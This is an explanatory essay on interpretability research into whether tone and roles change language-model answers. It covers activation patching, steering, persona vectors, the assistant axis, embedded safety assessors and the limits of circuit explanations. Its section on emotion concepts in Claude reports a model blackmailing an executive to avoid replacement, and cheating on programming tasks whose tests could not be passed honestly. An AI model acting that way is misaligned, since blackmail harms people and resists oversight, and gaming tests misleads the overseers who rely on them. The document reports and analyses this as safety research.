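Here h is the activations at a chosen layer, and v is a direction from frame B towards frame A. Suppose a toy model had only two activations per token, averaging (3, 1) for rude prompts (frame A) and (1, 1) for polite ones (frame B). Then v would be (2, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. The further a new prompt's activations lie along v, the more they resemble those of the rude prompts.

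The direction also includes anything else that differs between the two sets of prompts. If the rude prompts are shorter, the direction reflects length as well as rudeness. Accuracy tests have the same problem when their prompts differ in both.

### Changing the activations

Steering adds a multiple of v to the activations while the model is running. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, replace h with

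h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v, μ is the typical length of the activations at that layer, and c is the strength. At c = 0.05, the added push is 5% as long as typical activations.

If steering a model's activations changes its behaviour while the prompt and weights stay the same, the steering caused the change. But the change may not depend entirely on the direction chosen. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) steered models towards "yes" or "no" and, for comparison, in unrelated directions at right angles to that one. The intended direction always worked better, but the unrelated ones also flipped a noticeable share of answers. Steering also doesn't show that any real prompt moves the activations in the same direction or by as much.

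Activation patching uses activations from real prompts, so it comes closer to testing what the wording does. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the first prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the second prompt and record the answer.
3. Run the second prompt again, replacing the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones.

If the answer moves towards the first run's answer, the activations at that place carry at least part of the effect. This is causal evidence about a location in the model, but it doesn't show what the activations there represent.

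A single number in the residual stream often responds to several unrelated things. To separate them, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few learned features drawn from a large set. They usually label each feature from the texts that activate it most, so the label again rests on a correlation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that mainly respond to the input from features that mainly affect the output. A feature labelled "rude text" might therefore have little effect on the reply. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) recommends steering with a feature at several strengths and comparing it with groups of features and random directions before trusting its label.

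An attribution graph estimates, for a single prompt, how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the logit of the chosen token. Researchers generally compute the graph on a simplified substitute for the model, so it is a hypothesis about what causes the real model's output. To test it, they suppress a feature in the real model and check whether the output changes as predicted.

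### Patching a "please"

In this example with invented numbers, a researcher asks a 32-layer open-weight model 1,000 two-option questions. Each question is asked twice, once beginning with "Please answer" and once with "Now answer". "Please" and "now" are one token each, so the two prompts line up token for token. The model gets 40 questions right only with "please" and 36 right only with "now". Accuracy differs by 0.4 percentage points, but the model's answer changes on 76 questions, which are suitable for patching.

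On one of the 40, the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's is 0.6 with "please" and −0.4 with "now". The researcher runs the "now" version, copies in activations from the "please" run at one layer and one position, and measures the logit difference again. The share of the effect restored is

(patched − now) / (please − now)

If patching raises the difference from −0.4 to 0.3, the share is (0.3 + 0.4)/(0.6 + 0.4), or 70%, and the model answers correctly again.

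| Layer patched (invented data) | Logit difference after patching the first word | Share restored | Logit difference after patching the last token | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 95% | −0.40 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 70% | −0.30 | 10% |
| 18 | −0.20 | 20% | 0.30 | 70% |
| 26 | −0.40 | 0% | 0.55 | 95% |

In the early layers, the effect is at the word "please". Between layers 10 and 18, it moves to the last token of the prompt, where the model scores the first token of its reply. The researcher could next patch the attention operations in those layers one at a time to find which ones move the effect.

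This would locate the effect without showing that courtesy caused it. "Please" may be a more familiar opening, or "now" may suggest hurry. Repeating the test with "kindly", a rude word and another neutral word would help separate these explanations. The researcher should also run the patching on the 36 questions where "please" led to the wrong answer. If the same layers carry the effect on those questions, they aren't a mechanism for better answers.

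The percentage restored can also mislead when the two logit differences are nearly equal. If they were 0.02 and −0.01, a shift of 0.015 would count as restoring 50%, even though rounding alone might produce a shift that small. Setting a minimum gap between them in advance would exclude such cases.

### What patching shows about roles

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, used a similar design for roles. They told Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to answer the 14,024 questions in MMLU as a particular kind of student, such as a good student or an Asian student. Only one token differed between the 16 roles. The model did worse with negative descriptions than with positive ones, but the average difference in the probability of the right answer was 0.0027. If the model sampled its answers, that would be a difference of about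 38 correct answers.

Poonia and Jain then applied patching to questions that the model got right in one role and wrong in another. Each transformer layer contains an attention block, followed by a feed-forward block that processes each token separately. Patching the feed-forward blocks in layers 1 to 3 and the attention blocks in layers 9 to 11 had the most consistent effects. In the first feed-forward block, patching only the word that named the role worked almost as well as patching every token. They conclude that early layers build up a meaning for that word and middle layers use it to influence the answer.

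The study explains how a role can flip an answer, but the patching covered only questions whose answers had already flipped, so it doesn't show that roles matter a great deal. The average difference of 0.0027 is the better measure of how much these roles affected accuracy.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers*, chose a task on which role wording mattered more. They told Llama 3.1 8B that it was, for example, a capable search assistant that can rank passages accurately, or an unreliable one that ranks them wrongly, and then had it judge whether passages were relevant to a search query. On one test, its ranking quality ranged from 0.094 to 0.555 (1 is perfect) across the negative wordings. Results varied less across the positive wordings. When the model compared two passages at a time, some negative roles produced better rankings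 than no role.

The patching used ten pairs of positive and negative roles and 100 examples. The role's effect began at the role words in the lower layers, mixed with the task instruction in the middle layers and reached the last token in the upper layers. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B showed the same broad pattern, at somewhat different depths. No single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention block) had a large effect on its own, and the strongest restored about 12% of the logit difference.

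Patching the positions of the query or the passage made almost no difference. The role therefore seems to have changed how the model turned its reading of a passage into "yes" or "no", while leaving the reading itself largely unchanged. This is some evidence against the popular idea that an expert role gives a model a deeper understanding of the material. But the experiment compared good roles with bad ones, and the adverb had the largest effect of the three words that varied. "Wrongly" is close to an instruction to fail, so the experiment is better evidence of how a model follows that instruction than of how "expert" might help.

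### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. As Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the method, a model answers questions under one prompt that calls for a trait, such as evil, and another that suppresses it. A second model scores the replies and discards those that don't fit. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of remaining replies.

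The original work covered evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and hallucination. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that adding the vectors induced the unwanted behaviour and subtracting them suppressed it. The vectors also predicted how a model's character would shift after further training on narrow tasks. This is good evidence that the vectors affect behaviour.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) links these directions to ordinary prompts. It studied traits such as altruism and forgiveness in strategic games. Prompts shifted the models' activations along the directions for these traits, so wording and steering can act on some of the same internal patterns. But what the models said sometimes didn't match the strategies they played, so a model that sounds different in a role may not solve problems differently.

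Moskvoretskii and colleagues added an "impolite" vector and followed its development in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published versions saved during pretraining. Vectors for some traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished chat model. Instruction tuning reduced the effect of the impolite vector, which fits the polite example replies used at that stage.

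The impolite vector corresponds to rudeness in the model's own replies, not in the user's prompt. A model may respond to an insult with extra courtesy, so rudeness in the prompt and rudeness in the reply could move the activations in opposite directions. The experiments measured how strongly replies showed a trait, not whether they were correct.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which is closer to the advice about roles, used directions inside models for general roles such as "skeptic" and "judge" to reduce sycophancy. Selected roles achieved 68% of the effect of a direction built specifically to reduce sycophancy in a Gemma model, and 98% in a Qwen model. The skeptic and judge directions introduced no errors on 16 facts, but that is far too few to show whether a role helps or harms accuracy in general.

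### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped a much wider range of roles in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and paired each prompt with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average of all the roles from the average for the model's default behaviour.

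The result is a direction that measures how close a model is to its usual assistant character. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie near the assistant end, and bards, ghosts and hermits near the other. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen away from the assistant end and told it that it was an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Without steering, it said Alibaba had developed it.

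The largest practical effect concerned safety. Prompts that assigned a harmful character got harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without the character. To counter this, Lu and colleagues stopped the activations from moving too far from the assistant end:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies along the axis, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and ⟨h, v⟩ is 3, the formula adds 2v to h, which raises ⟨h, v⟩ to 5. Activations already above 5 stay unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, this limit reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the combined score on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

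The user's wording also moved models along the axis. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations in four areas and found that coding and writing kept models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position. Users request different things in emotional and practical messages, so this doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

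These results support the idea that a role, especially an extreme one, can change a model's character. They don't show that a role gives the model matching abilities, because the axis measures distance from the default, not expertise. Models given roles such as lawyer or researcher typically still described themselves as AI. Ordinary professional roles may therefore change little because they are already close to the default. This would fit the small effects on accuracy in outside tests, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

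### Emotion concepts in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of emotion inside a commercial model. The Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions, 205,200 in all. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

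The resulting vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. Changing only the dose of Tylenol a user mentioned taking, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, raised the "terrified" reading in the later layers. The vectors also distinguished the user's emotion from the tone of the coming reply. Readings just before Claude's reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the reply's emotional content, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

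In one of the eight test messages in that comparison, the user complained that Claude's last response was useless and had wasted their time. The "loving" reading rose before Claude replied, as it did for the other seven messages. This is some evidence that Claude prepares a warm reply to a displeased user, but it comes from a single message and doesn't show how accurate the reply was.

Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to test whether the vectors affect what the model does. In a fictional scenario, Claude is an AI system at a company and learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They measured how often Claude blackmailed the executive. They used an earlier version of the model because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test.

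| Steering, at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmail rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Towards "desperate" | 72 |
| Away from "desperate" | 0 |
| Towards "calm" | 0 |
| Away from "calm" | 66 |

They also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% with the strongest steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with the strongest steering towards it. On one task, the steered model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text.

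Other results show no simple link between positive emotions and good behaviour. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, and steering away from "nervous" increased it. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it harsher. A warmer model may therefore be less useful to someone who wants an accurate assessment.

These causal effects are large, but they don't establish the popular claim that kindness calms a chatbot and so improves its work. The experiments don't show that "please" moves Claude towards "calm", that it does so by anywhere near 5% of the typical activation length, or that such a move produces more right answers. They measured blackmail, cheating and flattery, and the programming tasks could not be solved honestly. The results give somewhat better support for caution about threatening an AI agent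 that can send email or edit its own tests, although the researchers amplified desperation directly and did not compare threatening and neutral versions of a user's request.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the text at hand. They also found no lasting mood, and a probe meant to detect a speaker's constant emotional state gave messy results on ordinary documents. An earlier insult can still affect later replies, because the model can draw on it through attention.

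Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, independently replicated part of this work by repeating the extraction on the pretrained-only version of Gemma 2 27B. The main direction again ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and its correlation with human ratings was 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. Much of this structure was already in the fixed lists of numbers that the model assigns to words before its first layer, so the map of emotions is weak evidence of anything like a mood. Hollowell did not repeat the steering experiments, which are the important ones for behaviour.

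### Does emotional steering make answers more accurate?

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, tested how emotion affects accuracy by steering learned features in layer 17 of Qwen3-8B while leaving the prompts unchanged. They varied the emotion on three scales: how positive it is, how intense it is, and how much control it implies. The model did best on logic, coding and maths problems at moderate settings and worst at extreme ones. Mild positivity raised the success rate by an average of 3.4% over neutral, and mild excitement by 4.7%.

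Changing the positivity setting on the logic problems produced a gap between the best and worst scores equal to 34.1% of the average score, compared with 3.4% for randomly chosen features used as a control. The emotion features clearly mattered more than random ones, but most of their effect probably came from extreme settings lowering scores. The average gain from positivity was no larger than the gap produced by random features.

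Some of the drop in accuracy may also have come from unfinished replies, which count as wrong even if the reasoning was sound. The model produced a readable answer within the length limit 33.1% more often with positive settings than with negative ones.

Repeated runs weakened another promising result. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) steered a model with emotion vectors while it worked on hacking challenges, and measured the share of subtasks it solved. "Calm" seemed to add 6.4 percentage points in a single run, but the gain fell to 2.9 points over three runs and 1.4 over five, and was 2.1 over ten. The opposite emotion, "desperate", added almost as much over ten runs (2.0 points), which suggests that calmness is a poor explanation for the gain.

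### Politeness itself

Most studies of tone inside language models concern the tone of the output. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) identified components that produce emotional expression and used them to make replies sound angry or happy. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) looked for features of slang shared between languages and used them to control how informal a model's text was. Neither paper tested whether a user's tone affects how accurately a model answers.

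A researcher could test the effect of politeness directly by combining several of these methods. They would first use many varied wordings to find a direction in the model's activations that represents politeness. They would then ask new questions with "please" while holding the activations along that direction at the value they have without the word. If this reversed the changes "please" had made to the answers, and holding a random direction fixed did not, the model's representation of politeness would be part of the cause. The researcher would still need to count how many answers "please" had changed from wrong to right to learn whether it made them more accurate.

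## Why is a full explanation from the weights still out of reach?

Language models are opaque in two ways. Outsiders can only query the leading commercial models, not inspect them. Companies could change that by releasing the weights, but people who have a model's weights still can't fully explain what it does.

### What outsiders can't see

Only OpenAI can record the activations of GPT-5-nano, the model whose accuracy fell by 11 points when Dobariya and Kumar added threats to its prompts. A researcher with the weights could copy activations from runs with neutral prompts into runs with threatening ones. This would help show whether the threats disturbed how the model processed the question or only its final choice between the options.

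Some of the missing information is in the system prompt. The one published for Claude Opus 4 includes an instruction to stay warm in emotional conversations, and a line like that could by itself explain why a chatbot answers an upset user gently. If a company keeps its prompt secret, outsiders can't check whether it contains such a line. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing their own system prompt through the company's programming interface, but their results may then differ from what app users see.

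Companies often hide a model's full reasoning too, or show only a summary. The full text would show whether a model reasons longer when threatened and whether it mentions the threat, though a model can react to tone without mentioning it.

Most of the advantage of rudeness in Penn State's 50-question study of GPT-4o disappeared in a rerun. A record of updates would show whether OpenAI had changed the model between the two.

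### What the new assessors may examine

Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outsiders more access in late 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, was receiving "employee-like access". METR's six researchers can use internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Syzov's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"* (2026).

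A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR again, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for each in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce adds details of its own agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it may examine | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
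| Goodfire | Model internals | Monitoring and debugging training |
| Apollo Research | Selected models, versions saved during training, relevant training data, monitoring systems | Finding out whether models work covertly against their developers |
| METR | Output from saved versions of one large training run, monitoring records | Finding bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed |
| Transluce | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, some internal tests, transcripts | Judging how well those tests detect deception and manipulation |

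Goodfire is the only one of the four whose announced task is to analyse model internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them. The others may learn a good deal about tone from raw reasoning or from model versions saved before and after a training stage. But none of the assessments is about politeness or expert roles.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the access far narrower than Sam Altman had promised, partly because assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them. Outsiders still have more access than they used to. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently they often tested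 only the final version of a model, shortly before its release.

The limits on publication matter more for the question of tone than the missing messages do. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. That report was about the pace of AI research, but an assessor who discovered why Claude reacts to threats might also be unable to publish the details.

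Access to the weights alone would not be enough for a full explanation. Anthropic's researchers had the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they studied its emotion vectors, but their experiments did not show whether a user's "please" makes the model's answers more accurate.

### Many concepts in few numbers

One obstacle is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. A toy model with only two activations per token can still represent three concepts by giving each its own direction:

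- rudeness: (1, 0)
- urgency: (−0.5, 0.87)
- medicine: (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer measures how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that concept's direction, adding the products and setting any negative result to zero. A rude prompt gives (1, 0), which produces a reading of 1 for rudeness and 0 for the other two concepts. This works well as long as the concepts seldom occur together. If a prompt is both rude and urgent, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and both readings drop to 0.5. If it is also about medicine, the three directions cancel out and all three readings are 0.

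If a researcher tries to remove rudeness by setting the first number to zero, the reading for urgency on an urgent but polite prompt falls from 1 to 0.75. The experiment therefore doesn't test the effect of rudeness alone.

Real models have many more dimensions. Gemma 2 27B uses 4,608 numbers per token, so two random directions overlap by only about 1/√4608, or 0.015. But many concepts are active at once, and if 100 unrelated ones each have a strength of 1, their overlaps add random noise of about √100 × 0.015 = 0.15 to the reading for any other concept. A "please" with a strength of 0.1 would be hard to detect on a single prompt. Averaging over many prompts would recover it, but wouldn't explain why one particular answer changed.

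Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the overlapping concepts into individual features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists duplicated features and features that change with the random seed among the method's failures. If "rude request" appears as one feature in one training run and as three in the next, the choice between those two descriptions is partly arbitrary.

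### Spread-out effects and backups

A frame's effect may also be spread across many parts of a model. If "please" raises the logit margin by 0.30 and forty attention heads contribute equally, each adds 0.0075, well below the 0.026 by which a change in numerical precision typically shifts the logits. Wang and Qi found no single head with a large effect even for role prompts, which differed far more than prompts with and without "please" do.

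Disabling one part of a model can make that part look unimportant when it isn't, because backup parts take over. Researchers found an example in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, while studying how it completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom passed the bill to". Certain attention heads copy the right name, "Anna". When the researchers disabled those heads, others that had been mostly inactive took over much of the copying.

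Suppose head A normally supplies the whole 0.30 from "please", and head B adds 0.25 only when A is missing. Disabling A lowers the margin by 0.05, so A seems to supply only a sixth of the effect. Disabling B alone changes nothing. Only disabling both lowers the margin by the full 0.30, but a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs to test. A third head could also be backing up the other two.

### What a replacement model leaves out

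The simplified model behind an attribution graph represents each layer's output as a sum of learned features, but the sum never matches the output exactly. Researchers can add the difference back as an error term so that the simplified model gives the same final answer as the original, but the error term is a list of numbers with no explanation.

The unexplained part of a layer's output matters more when the effect being studied is small. Suppose a layer adds 5.00 to the margin in favour of the right answer, and the features account for 4.85 of it. Explaining 97% is a good result for someone asking why the model knows the capital of France. But if "please" raises the layer's contribution from 5.00 to 5.10, the whole change could lie in the unexplained part, in which case the graphs with and without the word would look identical.

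### Several explanations for one behaviour

Researchers look for circuits, small parts of a network that can account for a behaviour. Several circuits may fit equally well, so even one that reproduces the behaviour perfectly may not show how the model produces it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call this a problem of identifiability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a term from statistics for whether the data allow only one answer.

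Researchers trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can get the same outputs through several different sets of intermediate steps. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

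The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had on average 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were doing, over 45,000 in total, and most of them were incompatible with one another. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved as each algorithm required, even when they altered the intermediate values. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

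The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, with a clear decline up to four functions. A language model is far larger and trained on far more tasks, so these results don't show which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple interpretations to disappear at scale has to show why.

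Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar result in GPT-2 itself. On the same name-completion task, they searched for a circuit and then for another that shared as few connections with it as possible. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both got every example right with the rest of the model switched off. They shared only 96 connections, compared with about 46 for random selections of the same size.

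Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one valid mechanism among many, and that these mechanisms coexist in normal operation rather than serving as backups. The claim that they coexist in normal operation is less certain. Removing the first circuit and leaving everything else in place reduced accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing between two names, even though 93% of the second circuit remained. The search favoured circuits whose removal would do this kind of damage, but a circuit that can do a task alone still may not be doing it inside the full model.

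The same ambiguity could affect explanations of rudeness. A model might become less confident because it detects an insult or because it detects unusual wording. If insults nearly always contain unusual wording, both explanations could fit the same activations and pass the same tests.

Changing the level of detail doesn't solve the problem either. In five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks were consistent but used much the same blocks for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but not consistent. A coarse circuit for "answering after a threat" might therefore closely resemble the circuits for unrelated tasks.

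### Why tone is an especially hard case

Most successful work on circuits concerns something a model does reliably, such as copying the right name. But the effect of tone is small on average, and its direction varies by question, as in Meincke and colleagues' comparison of "please" with "I order you".

If "please" raised the right answer's margin by 0.1 on half the questions and lowered it by 0.1 on the other half, through the same group of heads, patching those heads would show an average effect of zero. Patching them on one question at a time would show an effect, but the explanation might apply only to that question. For example, "please" may have made one sentence in a chemistry problem slightly easier to confuse with another, which would not explain its effect on a law question.

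Work on ordinary tasks suggests that this is a real danger. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can use different mechanisms for different examples of the same task. It found that a circuit taken from one variant of a task often reproduced the model's behaviour poorly on another. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which circuits changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts. A study of tone tests the effect of wording itself, so a difference between the circuits for polite and rude prompts means little unless it is larger than the difference between two neutral wordings.

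The final weights also don't show how training produced them. A weight could go from 0 to 0.3 through three increases of 0.1, or through an increase of 0.5 followed by a decrease of 0.2. So even a researcher who found the weights that make a model respond badly to insults couldn't tell from them alone whether the cause was angry web forums or the preferences of the people who rated replies.

Barez and colleagues review several other methods for tracing a model's behavior back to its training. One finds passages in the training data that match the model's output word for word, which works for a rare quotation but not for "please", which must occur very often. Another estimates how the weights would have changed if a given text had counted for more. The most direct test is to train the model again without certain texts, but that requires another training run. All three need the training data,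 which companies seldom release. Comparing versions saved during training takes less computation, but it can show only when a reaction to tone appeared, not which examples caused it.

Finally, an explanation found in an open-weight model may not hold for a closed one, although some mechanisms do seem to recur. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token after it will come next. They appear in models of different kinds and sizes, probably because copying earlier patterns helps any program predict text.

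A reaction to threats is less likely to be universal because companies choose different examples for later training. In the May 2026 study, threats had opposite effects on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-nano. Checking whether two models share a mechanism also takes a lot of work. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), comparing explanations normally requires fully interpreting each model first, which outsiders can't begin to do for a closed model.

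### How much should interpretability explain?

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these problems. Barez and colleagues describe an "ambitious" approach, which aims to explain all of a model's mechanisms, and a "pragmatic" one, which judges methods by how well they work on particular safety tasks. Other researchers rely mainly on behavioural testing and don't try to look inside the model.

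The recurring induction heads are the best evidence here for the ambitious approach, because they suggest that some of what models learn is orderly enough to describe once and recognise again. Having many possible explanations doesn't necessarily rule the approach out either, since the present tests may be too lenient. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and justify leaving out any component. The approach would succeed if researchers could predict from the weights which new questions will get a different answer when "please" is added, and in which direction the answer will change, with too little error to hide the effect. But if these changes come from thousands of tiny influences that differ from question to question, a complete explanation may be nearly as long as the computation itself.

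A pragmatic researcher can accept several incompatible explanations as long as one of them is useful. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute in which critics argued that a popular method could give misleading accounts of how a model works, and its defenders replied, among other things, that the accounts still let researchers predict and control the model. By this standard, Lu and colleagues already succeeded when they limited activations along the assistant axis, since this made harmful replies much rarer without lowering the models' overall ability score. Goodfire's work at OpenAI has similarly practical goals. A comparable success for tone would be a monitor that warns when an insult is about to lower accuracy, or an adjustment that cancels the loss without changing anything else.

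Such tools may fail on inputs unlike those used to build them. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk of the whole field.

The case for behavioural testing is strong here. A user can find out whether rudeness reduces accuracy by testing a dated version of the model on enough fresh questions, without identifying a circuit. The test succeeds if it estimates the average effect to within about a point and the result holds up when someone else repeats it. Barez and colleagues object that behavioural methods can miss serious failures, such as a model that only appears to share its developers' goals, though they also doubt that today's mechanistic methods are good enough to catch them. The objection has less force for courtesy, because deception is unlikely to explain a two-point difference in exam scores.

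A better objection is that behavioural results can be poor guides to untested prompts. GPT-5-nano's large loss under threats in May 2026 was gone in July, after the researchers had changed both the threats and the instructions. Anyone who knew only one of these results would have predicted the other wrongly. An explanation of the May result might have shown whether the abuse, the single-letter format or something else caused the loss, and so what to expect when one of them changed.

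A prediction test could measure how much a model's internals add to what its behaviour already shows. Two teams would get the same open-weight model and 1,000 new questions, and would predict which answers change when the prompt begins with "please". The behavioural team could use the logit margins, since near-ties flip most easily. The other team could also use the activations. If its predictions were no better, the internal explanation would have added nothing useful about those flips.
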